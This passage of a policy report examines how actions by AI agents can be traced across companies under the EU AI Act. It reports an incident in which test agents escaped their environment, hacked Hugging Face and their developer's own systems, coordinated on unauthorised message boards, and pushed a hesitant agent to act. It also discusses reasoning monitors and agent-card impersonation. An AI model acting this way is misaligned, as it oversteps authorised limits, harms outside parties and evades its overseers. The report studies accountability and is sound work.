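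Identifiers that both companies recognise would let each record who it was dealing with. Company A could record which instance of company B's agent answered, where it might otherwise log only "company B". Company B could record that lead agent 2b09 was asking on the employer's behalf, where it might otherwise log only "customer 5520". Each company would need a way to check the other's identifiers, such as a registry that both trust.

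*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also describes taint tracing, an established security technique in which software tags each piece of information with its origin and keeps the tag attached through every later step. The words "dismissed for misconduct" would still carry a tag pointing to company B's task when they reached the ranking subagent's input.

Even linked logs can omit a change in what an agent is allowed to do. The framework gives the example of a company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Even if the buyer's and seller's agents had identical records of the deal, an investigator would also need the buyer's access-control records to see that the limit had changed.

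### What Agent2Agent passes on

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which reached version 1.0 in March 2026, provides some of the information needed to trace a call between two companies' agents. When company A's agent sends a request, company B's agent can open a task and give it an ID. A second, optional ID groups related tasks. The A2A specification requires timestamps to use UTC, which removes confusion over time zones but does not correct a slow clock.

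The task ID can serve as the shared reference only if both companies log it. The A2A guidance for businesses recommends, but does not require, logging the task ID and passing on "trace context", a set of labels for following one request through several systems. Company B's agent may also answer a simple request with a direct message instead of opening a task, in which case there is no task ID to log.

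According to the guidance, A2A messages carry no user or client identity, so A2A itself does not show company B whom a request is for. Company B identifies the caller from the credentials sent with the web request, and the two companies decide what those credentials contain. If company A's agent uses company A's own access key, company B learns that the request comes from company A but not that the employer is the principal. A delegation token could name the employer and the lead agent, but A2A does not require one. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents, shows what a token tied to a single A2A task might look like but says the project does not currently issue such tokens.

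AGNTCY also points out that an A2A request has no field naming the operation the caller wants. Company A's agent might write "check this applicant's references", and company B's agent works out from the text what to do. If company B's agent also searches the applicant's social media, the two companies can argue about whether company A asked for it. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation. Company B would use the declaration only to limit what its agent may do, because a caller could otherwise use it to claim permissions it does not have.

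Version 1.0 does let an agent pause a task to ask for authorisation. Suppose company B's agent wants to contact the candidate's current manager, who may not know that she is looking for another job. It can pause and ask company A's agent, which can pause its own task and pass the question to the employer's staff. Both companies could then log the question and the answer. However, the protocol does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how someone can withdraw it. If a recruiter clicks "approve", the companies still need their own rule on whether this allows one email or several.

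Across all kinds of agent systems, Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that reliably meet three conditions from end to end: someone can trace each consequential action to a human principal, the action stays within what that person delegated, and the person can contest it afterwards.

### A component, a separate system or an outside service?

EU law does not say directly whose system company B's agent belongs to. Because the reference put the candidate last, company B's agent could count as part of company A's high-risk system under the single-system rule in the European Commission's draft guidelines. But that rule mainly targets providers that split up their own products, and it is less clear how it applies to an agent that another company developed and sells separately.

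Much depends on how company B supplies the agent.

| How company B supplies its agent | Most likely status | Who has logging duties for company B's part |
|---|---|---|
| Sells it for checking job applicants | A high-risk system in its own right | Company B, as provider |
| Builds it solely as a part of company A's product | A component of company A's system | Company A, as provider of the whole |
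| Offers a general fact-checking agent and clearly excludes hiring | An outside service | Possibly nobody, beyond company A's record of the request and answer |
| Publishes the software under an open-source licence, and company A runs it | A component of company A's system | Company A |

In the original example, company B sells a reference-checking agent for recruitment, so the first row probably applies. The agent evaluates how people behaved at work, which likely counts as profiling and would rule out the exemption for minor tasks. Company B would then have to build in logging and keep the logs it controls. Company A or the employer, whichever uses the agent under its own authority, would also be its deployer.

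The gap is in the third row. Company B might sell an agent that verifies all kinds of statements about people and companies, for journalists and insurers as well as software developers. If company B's materials consistently excluded use in hiring, it could argue, as company D could about its office agent, that it is not the provider of a high-risk system.

### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act is meant to help providers that depend on other companies. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components or processes "used or integrated" in the high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with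 the Act.

CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the duty to have an agreement extends to suppliers whose own products are not high-risk. Company B could therefore need an agreement with company A even as an outside service, because company A's agent uses that service.

The article does not mention logs, so the companies may disagree about whether company A needs them. Company B could argue that a description of its agent and notice of any major changes are enough. Company A could reply that its system must be traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, and that nobody can trace a rejection without knowing the source of the reference that caused it. Company A's argument is stronger here because the reference decided the outcome. It would be much weaker for a service that only converts CVs between file formats.

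The scope of "used" is also unclear. An agent may consult dozens of websites during one job. Read literally, the article might require company A to sign an agreement with a map website that its agent used to estimate a candidate's commute. It would be more workable to say that a company "supplies" a service only when company A is its customer. Company B would then be a supplier if company A has an account with it, but perhaps not if company A's agent found it on the open web.

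Company C's position is similarly uncertain. The amended text names AI models, and company A's system uses company C's model, but only through company B's agent. Companies A and C may never have dealt with each other, so in practice company A would probably have to ask company B to get what company A needs from company C.

Suppliers that release their tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence do not need an agreement. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page explains that these developers should not have to meet requirements aimed at the commercial supply chain, though the Act encourages them to document their work. The exception does little harm to traceability if company A downloads the software and runs it on its own servers, because company A can then log everything. If company B charges for running open-source software on its own servers,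 it would be hard to argue that the service itself is exempt. The exception does not cover general-purpose AI models, so company C could not avoid an agreement by publishing its model openly.

### Records that neither company has to keep

Even if company B's agent is a component of company A's high-risk system, the retention duty may not cover company B's records. Company A can argue that the records are not under its control because they are on company B's servers. Company B can argue that it is a supplier, and that the duty applies only to providers and deployers. Both could be right, in which case company B could delete the email about the wrong person the next day.

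This wording also gives company A a reason not to ask for too much of company B's logs. If its contract entitles it to copies, they come under its control and it has to store them for at least six months. Without them, it also has less to hand over to an authority. But asking for nothing is risky, because Article 12 separately requires company A's system to be capable of suitable logging. An authority could reasonably object to a recruitment system that relies on an outside agent for decisive evidence and records only the conclusion.

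The gap is widest when company B's agent is not high-risk and no contract covers its records. Company B may then have no duty under the Act to keep a log. Company A may have broken Article 25(4) by using a supplier without an agreement, but fining company A would not recover the missing record.

### Monitoring interactions and reporting incidents

Under Article 72(2), company A's monitoring after sale must cover relevant interactions with other AI systems. Company A could, for example, have a person recheck a sample of company B's references each month. If any errors it found were concentrated among candidates with common surnames, company A would have good reason to suspect that company B's agent was mixing up candidates.

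*Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Nugteren) argues that this duty covers only the interactions a single provider can see. Company A analyses those interactions, but the Act has no mechanism for combining its findings with those of company B or company B's other customers. Ten recruitment companies using the same supplier might each notice two odd references a month and dismiss them as chance, although the 20 similar errors together would be an obvious pattern.

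Some failures also arise only when systems work together. Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. The researchers were studying how someone could deliberately misuse a combination of safe models, so the figures do not measure how often honestly run agents fail together. Still, the result shows why testing company A's and company B's agents separately may not be enough.

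Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. One mistaken reference would probably not qualify, but unlawful discrimination would. This could happen if company B's agent repeatedly mixed up people from an ethnic minority in which a few surnames are very common, and employers rejected many of them as a result.

The reports could still be fragmented. Company A would report the biased rankings to a national authority. If company B's agent was not high-risk, company B would have nothing to report under Article 73. If company C's model was powerful enough to count as posing systemic risk, company C would report serious incidents involving it to the AI Office. As Nugteren points out, each company can describe only what its own logs contain, so no authority would automatically receive a complete account. Nugteren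 adds that the draft guidelines on Article 73 give users, researchers and civil society groups no way to report incidents, although a group that advises job seekers might notice the bias before any of the companies.

### Common standards and joint investigations

Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Mila research institute who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, proposes several remedies:

- European standards bodies would support common standards for verifiable agent identifiers and for logging across providers. The logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct a sequence of interactions, with more detail and longer retention where the risks are greater.
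- The Commission and the AI Office would issue guidance on joint investigations. It would explain when companies should investigate together, what each must share at a minimum, and what the AI Office should do when an incident crosses borders.
- The AI Office and the EU's cybersecurity agency would write templates that help deployers ask for identifiers and logs when they buy an agent.
- Providers would have to disclose when several agents contributed to an output.

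The last proposal would help the candidate directly, because she might learn that another company's agent had supplied information about her. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on Article 50, company B's agent would probably have to tell the former employer's staff that it is an AI system, but nobody would have to tell the candidate about company B.

Nugteren wants to test these ideas in pilot projects before they become binding. Most of them could be adopted through the Act's existing procedures for standards and guidance, which would be quicker than passing a new law. Guidance can explain what company A must ask of company B, but it cannot create a logging duty for company B if the Act contains none.

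*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, instead assumes that companies whose agents regularly work together will agree on common rules, perhaps through a marketplace they all use. Each company would keep and sign the part of the log that covers its own agents, and a shared identity system would join the parts. Company B's signature would commit it to the version of events in its log, so it could not later give a different one without contradicting itself, but the signature would not prove that company B's agent sent the email.

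The framework also recommends that the rules define important terms, require companies to share incident reports, and specify what evidence counts in a dispute. For companies A and B, a definition of "verified" might have prevented the mistake.

### Contract terms on logs

Two companies can adopt many of these measures by themselves. A contract between companies A and B might include the following terms:

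- Both companies record the same reference for each check and synchronise their clocks.
- Company B records whom its agent contacted and how it matched the reply to the candidate.
- Company B keeps these records for as long as company A keeps its own, and for longer if someone complains.
- Company B sends company A a hash of each record with its answer, so that company A can detect later changes.
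- Company B hands over the record of a disputed check within an agreed number of days.
- Company B obtains similar promises from company C and from any other company whose agent it calls.

The AI Office could make such terms more common. According to *Article 25 responsibilities along the AI value chain*, which reproduces the article, the Office may recommend voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. If those terms included a clause on logs, a small recruitment company could ask a large supplier for it instead of negotiating its own.

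### Company B's interest in secrecy

Company B has good reasons not to share its log with company A. The log may reveal how B's agent finds former employers, which is the service B sells. It may also name people who criticised a former colleague in confidence, or contain data about other customers. A2A allows for this by letting agents work together without access to each other's memory, tools or internal reasoning.

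A logging standard could solve much of the problem by separating a small shared record from the detailed one. The shared record might contain the task reference, the time, the version of company B's agent and the type of source it used. Company B would keep the rest, and company A could still use the hash in the contract terms above to detect changes.

The August 2026 framework also mentions having an agent prove a specific claim without disclosing the data behind it. Company B might prove that the date of birth in the reference matched the one company A had sent, without naming the former employer. That check would have exposed the confusion immediately. However, this method works only for questions someone thought of in advance, and an investigator often does not know what to ask until after reading the log.

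A joint investigation by an independent investigator looks like the best way to deal with secrecy. The investigator could read both logs and tell company A only that company B's agent had matched the wrong person. Nugteren proposes that voluntary pilots explore how much companies should disclose after an investigation. But a company that expects to be found at fault has a reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme. A contract can oblige company B to take part, but only if company A has enough bargaining power to get the clause.

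### An agent chosen while the job is running

The remedies are weaker when company A has never heard of company B and has signed no agreement with it. For example, company A's lead agent might need a reference from Brazil, search for an agent that can obtain one, and find company B's.

A2A lets company A's agent read company B's agent card. But Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol has no standard registry of agents, and that even with a signed card, company A must still decide whether to trust the company behind the signature. In one known attack, an impostor copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where requests are sent. Company A's log might then name company B even though the candidate's data went to someone else. Company A's agent should therefore check the signature and save a copy of the card with the request, since the card may have changed or disappeared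 by the time anyone investigates.

Company B also needs to know who is calling. AGNTCY explains that company A would normally have to register its agent with company B and exchange a secret before the first call, and do the same for every other agent and partner. A draft internet standard would let an agent use a web address as its identifier, and company B could look up company A's details and public key at that address. This would make it practical for company B to identify agents that haven't registered with it, but it would confirm only that the caller controls the web address. The draft does not require either company to keep a log.

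Common standards would help most here, because two companies with no prior relationship would already be keeping compatible records if they followed the same standard. The shared rules in the August 2026 framework would not help, since they apply only to companies that have joined. In open settings without common rules, the framework advises companies to assume any unknown agent may be hostile.

The agents might be able to make a contract themselves. Company B could publish its terms, including a promise to keep logs, and company A's agent could accept them before sending the request. It is unclear whether this would count as the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. Even if it did, company A would have to take whatever terms company B offered.

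The simplest solution is for Company A to give its agent a list of suppliers with which it has contracts and block all others. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar practical conclusion, arguing that a provider's basic task is to make a complete inventory of its agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Company A cannot complete this inventory if the agent may call anyone. The restriction makes the agent somewhat less flexible, which is acceptable in recruitment but would be a greater loss for a research or shopping agent, whose usefulness may depend on finding new services.

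### Companies outside the EU

Suppose company B is in Brazil. According to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the Act covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market wherever they are based, so it still applies if company B sells a high-risk system there. It also covers providers abroad when people in the EU use their system's output, as the employer does here. So company B is in much the same legal position as a European company, and its logging duties again depend largely on whether its agent is high-risk.

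Enforcement is harder. If company B's agent is not high-risk, company B may have no EU representative that an authority could ask for the logs. A European authority also cannot simply search a server in Brazil, so joint investigations would depend on company B's voluntary cooperation or on help from the Brazilian authorities.

Technical standards work across borders more easily, because companies can adopt them without a treaty. A2A is already one such standard, although it only recommends logging. Contracts also work across borders. Company A could insist on EU law and an EU court, or require company B to deposit an encrypted copy of each record with a neutral company in Europe. The deposit is safer, because a court order against a foreign company can take years to enforce and the log might not last that long. Company B's records would contain personal data, so the companies would also have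 to follow the EU's rules on sending it abroad.

### Does existing law already cover this?

The gap in the AI Act arguably matters less than it seems. Company A sold the employer a recruitment agent and must answer to the employer if the product does not work as promised, whichever supplier caused the fault. Company A can then claim against company B under their own contract. Each company therefore has a financial reason to demand records from the next, and to keep its own in case of a dispute. Manufacturers already deal with faulty parts this way, without needing a special identifier for every part.

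Nannini and colleagues list the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the revised Product Liability Directive among the EU laws that apply alongside the Act. The GDPR is more useful to the candidate. It applies whether or not company B's agent is high-risk, and she can ask the employer to tell her who received her data, which could lead her to company B. She can also ask for inaccurate data to be corrected. If company B handles her data on behalf of company A or the employer, the GDPR requires a written contract with company B, whether or not Article 25(4) of the Act applies.

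The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and can make the maker of a defective component liable along with the maker of the whole product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, can presume that the product was defective. This would be a strong incentive to keep logs if company B's agent had caused a physical injury. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not merely losing the chance of a job, so the candidate would have to rely on discrimination law, data protection law or national rules on negligence.

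Contract law has a similar limit, because the candidate is not a party to any of the contracts. The employer may have little interest in suing company A over one rejected applicant, particularly if it was happy with the person it hired. Company A may prefer keeping a cheap supplier to arguing about a single reference. The financial incentives work better when the business customer suffers the loss, as when an agent orders the wrong goods, than when an outsider does.

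Existing law is also usually enforced only after someone complains. A court can order company B to produce its log, but not if company B never kept one or lawfully deleted it before the candidate knew that company B existed.

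## How well has tracing worked in practice?

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is probably the best-documented case in which someone had to trace agents back to a company. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test, left the test environment and broke into its systems to look for them. It took nine days from the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's production systems to discover that the agents were OpenAI's.

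### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when the language-model system that sorts its security alerts flagged it in the week beginning 13 July. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly attributed the attack to autonomous agents. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents ran on, or whether it was commercial or freely downloadable. It had already reported the breach to law enforcement.

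The technical report by OpenAI supplies most of the other dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that an intruder has taken over an internal service, and shuts it down |
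| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | The agents compromise Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI, which is a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 July | The two companies compare findings, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
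| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim of its own agents. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but OpenAI's later report says that on 19 July nothing yet connected this activity to Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

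### The records that led back to OpenAI

Three matches between the companies' records established the link. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's platform, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the hostname (network name) of one of OpenAI's internal services.

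Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies the reply about the credentials as the moment OpenAI realised what had happened. Any one of the three matches would have been weaker evidence by itself. The agents worked through several other people's machines and accounts, so the hostname alone could have meant that OpenAI was another victim.

None of this evidence was an agent identifier, and no single log contained all of it. The companies found the link by comparing what each had collected separately, as Chocron and colleagues would expect. Finding it took about a day once they had something to compare.

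Hugging Face also reconstructed the agents' actions in considerable detail. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face's own platform logs supplied only part of this. The agents had been using an outside machine as a base, and while fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that machine and then matched them with its own records. This was partly luck, because a more careful attacker might have deleted the logs.

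Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that reconstructing so many actions from the logs by hand was impractical. Hugging Face used AI agents instead, and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could download and run on its own computers. An equality body or a small company investigating an attack might not have such a model ready.

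### Would an agent identifier have helped?

An identifier would probably not have prevented the breach. The proposals concern deployed agents that deal openly with other people's services. OpenAI meant these agents to stay in an isolated test environment, so it had little reason to give them an identifier for outsiders to read.

Even if OpenAI had done so, the label might not have reached Hugging Face. The agents used credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed on the internet, so some of their requests appeared to come from those users. They also sent many requests through outside machines. OpenAI could have set up its network to label all outgoing traffic, but requests from those outside machines would not have carried the label.

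Labels on the requests that came directly from OpenAI's network could still have saved time, because Hugging Face would have known which company to call, perhaps as early as 13 July. Most of the damage to Hugging Face was done by then, but the agents spent the next six days attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. An early call might have led OpenAI to stop the tests before that happened.

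The identifier would have worked only if it had led to someone at OpenAI who could recognise the agents and switch them off. The two companies were already in contact on 17 July, but neither knew that OpenAI was the source. A general security address would have had limited use unless the people answering it could search the records of internal tests.

### Would a fuller log have helped?

OpenAI already had extensive records of its agents' actions, final outputs and written reasoning, which its investigators could later read. The more serious failure was that nobody reviewed these records in time, or understood the warning signs well enough to stop the tests.

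There were at least three chances to do so. In late May, a team saw an agent use the message board and get onto the internet. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, other responders found evidence of a serious compromise, but the leaders in charge did not understand the significance of the messages between agents. More detailed log entries would not obviously have changed any of these decisions.

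Real-time monitoring might have detected the agents' behaviour before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI used AI monitors to check the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the check after the event. The result may also be too favourable, because OpenAI says it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

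OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests tool-using agents on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This addresses the decision of 27 June more directly than a longer log would, because the test would no longer continue by default while staff worked out what the alert meant.

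OpenAI and Hugging Face might have found the link before 20 July if they had been able to search each other's recent security records for matching credentials or accounts. But companies have good reasons not to open such records to each other, particularly during an attack, when they don't yet know who is responsible.

### Victims who may not have known

Tracing was also needed in the other direction, to find the people the agents had affected. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read information in the other two. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners.

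The users of the two accounts that the agents only read may well have noticed nothing. An identifier helps people find the source of suspicious activity they have already seen, but these users might never have started looking. They depended on OpenAI to search its own records and tell the services.

The same search turned up older activity. According to the OpenAI technical report, agents in an unrelated workload in May used six exposed Hugging Face credentials to set up a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. The discovery still shows the value of keeping logs for longer than 30 days, since the May records would otherwise have been gone when the investigation began in late July.

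### Which of the agents did it?

To fix its models and safeguards, OpenAI also had to find out what individual agents had done. It found that an unreleased research model had produced most of the activity, and that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had played a smaller part. It could often trace specific actions to individual agents. For example, it found that one GPT-5.6 agent had copied part of a private dataset into a public one.

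Identity records were not much help in tracing messages to individual agents. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for the internal service where the first message board appeared, so the credential could not show which of them had written a message. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July. The agents then built a second board that required no credential, so individual credentials would not have shown which agent wrote those messages either.

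Copies of the same model also behaved differently, which supports the case for tracking individual instances. Some agents that found the message board joined in, while others refused because they judged the activity unethical.

Delegation records might also miss the cause of an action. In one exchange, an agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that it should not, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

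This could happen without either agent having started the other, and the second agent had no authority to delegate. The nested "act" claims in a delegation token would therefore not record a message that merely persuaded an agent to act. An investigator would need to see what the first agent had read just before it acted. OpenAI could see this because it had both agents' records, but companies A and B in the recruitment case would each have only one agent's records.

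### Experiments on finding the agent at fault

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, tested how well language models can work out from a log which agent caused a failure and at which step. The researchers collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then tried giving a model the whole log at once, showing it the log one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake.

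The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%, so an investigator who relied on it would have blamed the wrong agent nearly half the time.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models tested, which included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are far weaker than those available at the end of 2026. Hugging Face's success with 17,600 actions also suggests that models have become useful for analysing very long logs. But Hugging Face was reconstructing a sequence of events, which is easier than identifying the decisive one, and it had no answer key to score the result against.

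Part of the difficulty would remain even with a much better model. To identify a decisive step, an investigator has to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but a log records only what did happen. The investigator could correct the suspected mistake and rerun the task from that point, but a language model may give a different answer each time, and outside systems may have changed. Several reruns would give a better idea than one of whether the correction changes the outcome.

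The definition can also be misleading about who is accountable. Suppose company A's lead agent left out the rejected candidate's date of birth, and company B's agent then matched her to someone else with the same name. Including the date might have prevented the mistake, so the earliest decisive step would be company A's. A court could still hold company B mainly responsible if checking identities was the service it sold. A court may also blame someone who took no step, such as an employer who never checked the rejections.

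The experiment gave the models an easier problem than many investigators face. The logs came from systems whose records the researchers could read, and everyone already knew that the task had failed. In a real dispute, entries may be missing or someone may have altered the log.

### A source that cooperated

Several circumstances made tracing easier in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had developed the models, started the agents and set their task, so investigators did not have to distinguish between a developer, a provider and a deployer. Its security team investigated the alert, contacted Hugging Face and disclosed the result within two days. Specialists from the security company CrowdStrike helped check the findings, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, independently reviewed the models' behaviour.

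On 16 July, Hugging Face thought the attacker might be running a downloaded model without restrictions. If a criminal had been doing that, no model company would have had a record of the agents' reasoning, and nobody would have called four days later about stolen credentials. Hugging Face could still have reconstructed much of what the agents did, but the trail might have ended at a rented server or someone else's account. The same might happen with an agent that had no owner, or whose owner had lost control of it.

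The company behind an agent may also be somewhere that the agent's victims cannot easily reach. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Technical clues might have pointed to the company just as clearly, but confirming them without its help would have been harder.

Even with OpenAI's full cooperation, finding the source did not settle whether OpenAI was legally responsible. Schneier asks why nobody is prosecuting the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law Amazon relied on against Perplexity. He compares the breach to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from its author's experiment in 1988 and spread across the early internet. OpenAI says no human directed the agents' actions. That could matter a good deal in a criminal case, where a prosecutor would normally have to show what a person intended, but it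 matters less in deciding who should pay for the damage.

### What the European Commission asked the laboratories

The breach was also an early test of whether a regulator could get records from AI companies. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that from 2 August the AI Office could demand documentation from developers of the most advanced models, evaluate the models and request access to them. Anthropic, like OpenAI, had questions to answer, because it had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

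Both companies first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews as reporting that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, said in October that the Office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

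The answer to the Commission's question about the number of incidents depends heavily on records, because a company can count only the incidents it recorded and later recognised. OpenAI found that its agents had also entered outside accounts in other tests, but only after the Hugging Face breach prompted a wider review. A company that searched less thoroughly could honestly report a lower number.

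Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This matters for logs because OpenAI's explanation of the breach relies heavily on what its agents wrote while reasoning. If future models write down less of their reasoning, or write it less informatively, investigators will learn less from an equally complete log.

The Commission also has to decide how far it can trust the replies. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what developers say about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify it. That seems reasonable, since the AI Office would otherwise be in much the same position as a counterparty reading company A's log. The unit that Stan describes had 36 staff in July, which is a small number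 to check the records of several large laboratories.

On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying the replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of their yearly sales. However, the Act exempts research activities, and legal experts question whether it covers incidents during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risks. So a regulator can know exactly which company's agents acted and be unsure whether its law applies.

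### How many agents can be identified today

The Hugging Face breach is weak evidence of how well tracing works in everyday dealings with agents, such as when a shop receives an order from one. The best evidence for these cases is how many agents can be recognised at all. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that few of the agents it covered could be recognised, and only one signed its requests.

These findings describe products and don't measure what share of visits by agents carry a signature. That share could be large if the one agent that signs its requests is very popular, or close to zero if it is rarely used. Agents that people build for themselves or for fraud may also be less likely to identify themselves than the prominent products the Index covers.

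The share of agent traffic that is signed is hard to measure. A website can count signed requests, but it also has to know how many unsigned requests came from agents. If it counts agents that imitate human visitors as people, it will overestimate the proportion of agents that identify themselves.

Evidence about what companies can trace internally is also limited. Otsuka and colleagues found shared access keys in many organisations, which suggests that these organisations may struggle to tell their agents apart. Even OpenAI, a leading laboratory, had agents sharing a credential. But it could later distinguish them by other records, so a shared key does not always make tracing impossible and may only slow it.

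A survey of keys also doesn't show what companies log, how long they keep it or whether anyone can find the relevant entry. Dai and colleagues audited the tools for building agents, but some companies that use those tools may keep records elsewhere. A more direct test would give a company the time and content of a suspicious request, as a victim would, and measure how long the company took to identify the agent instance and the customer behind it.
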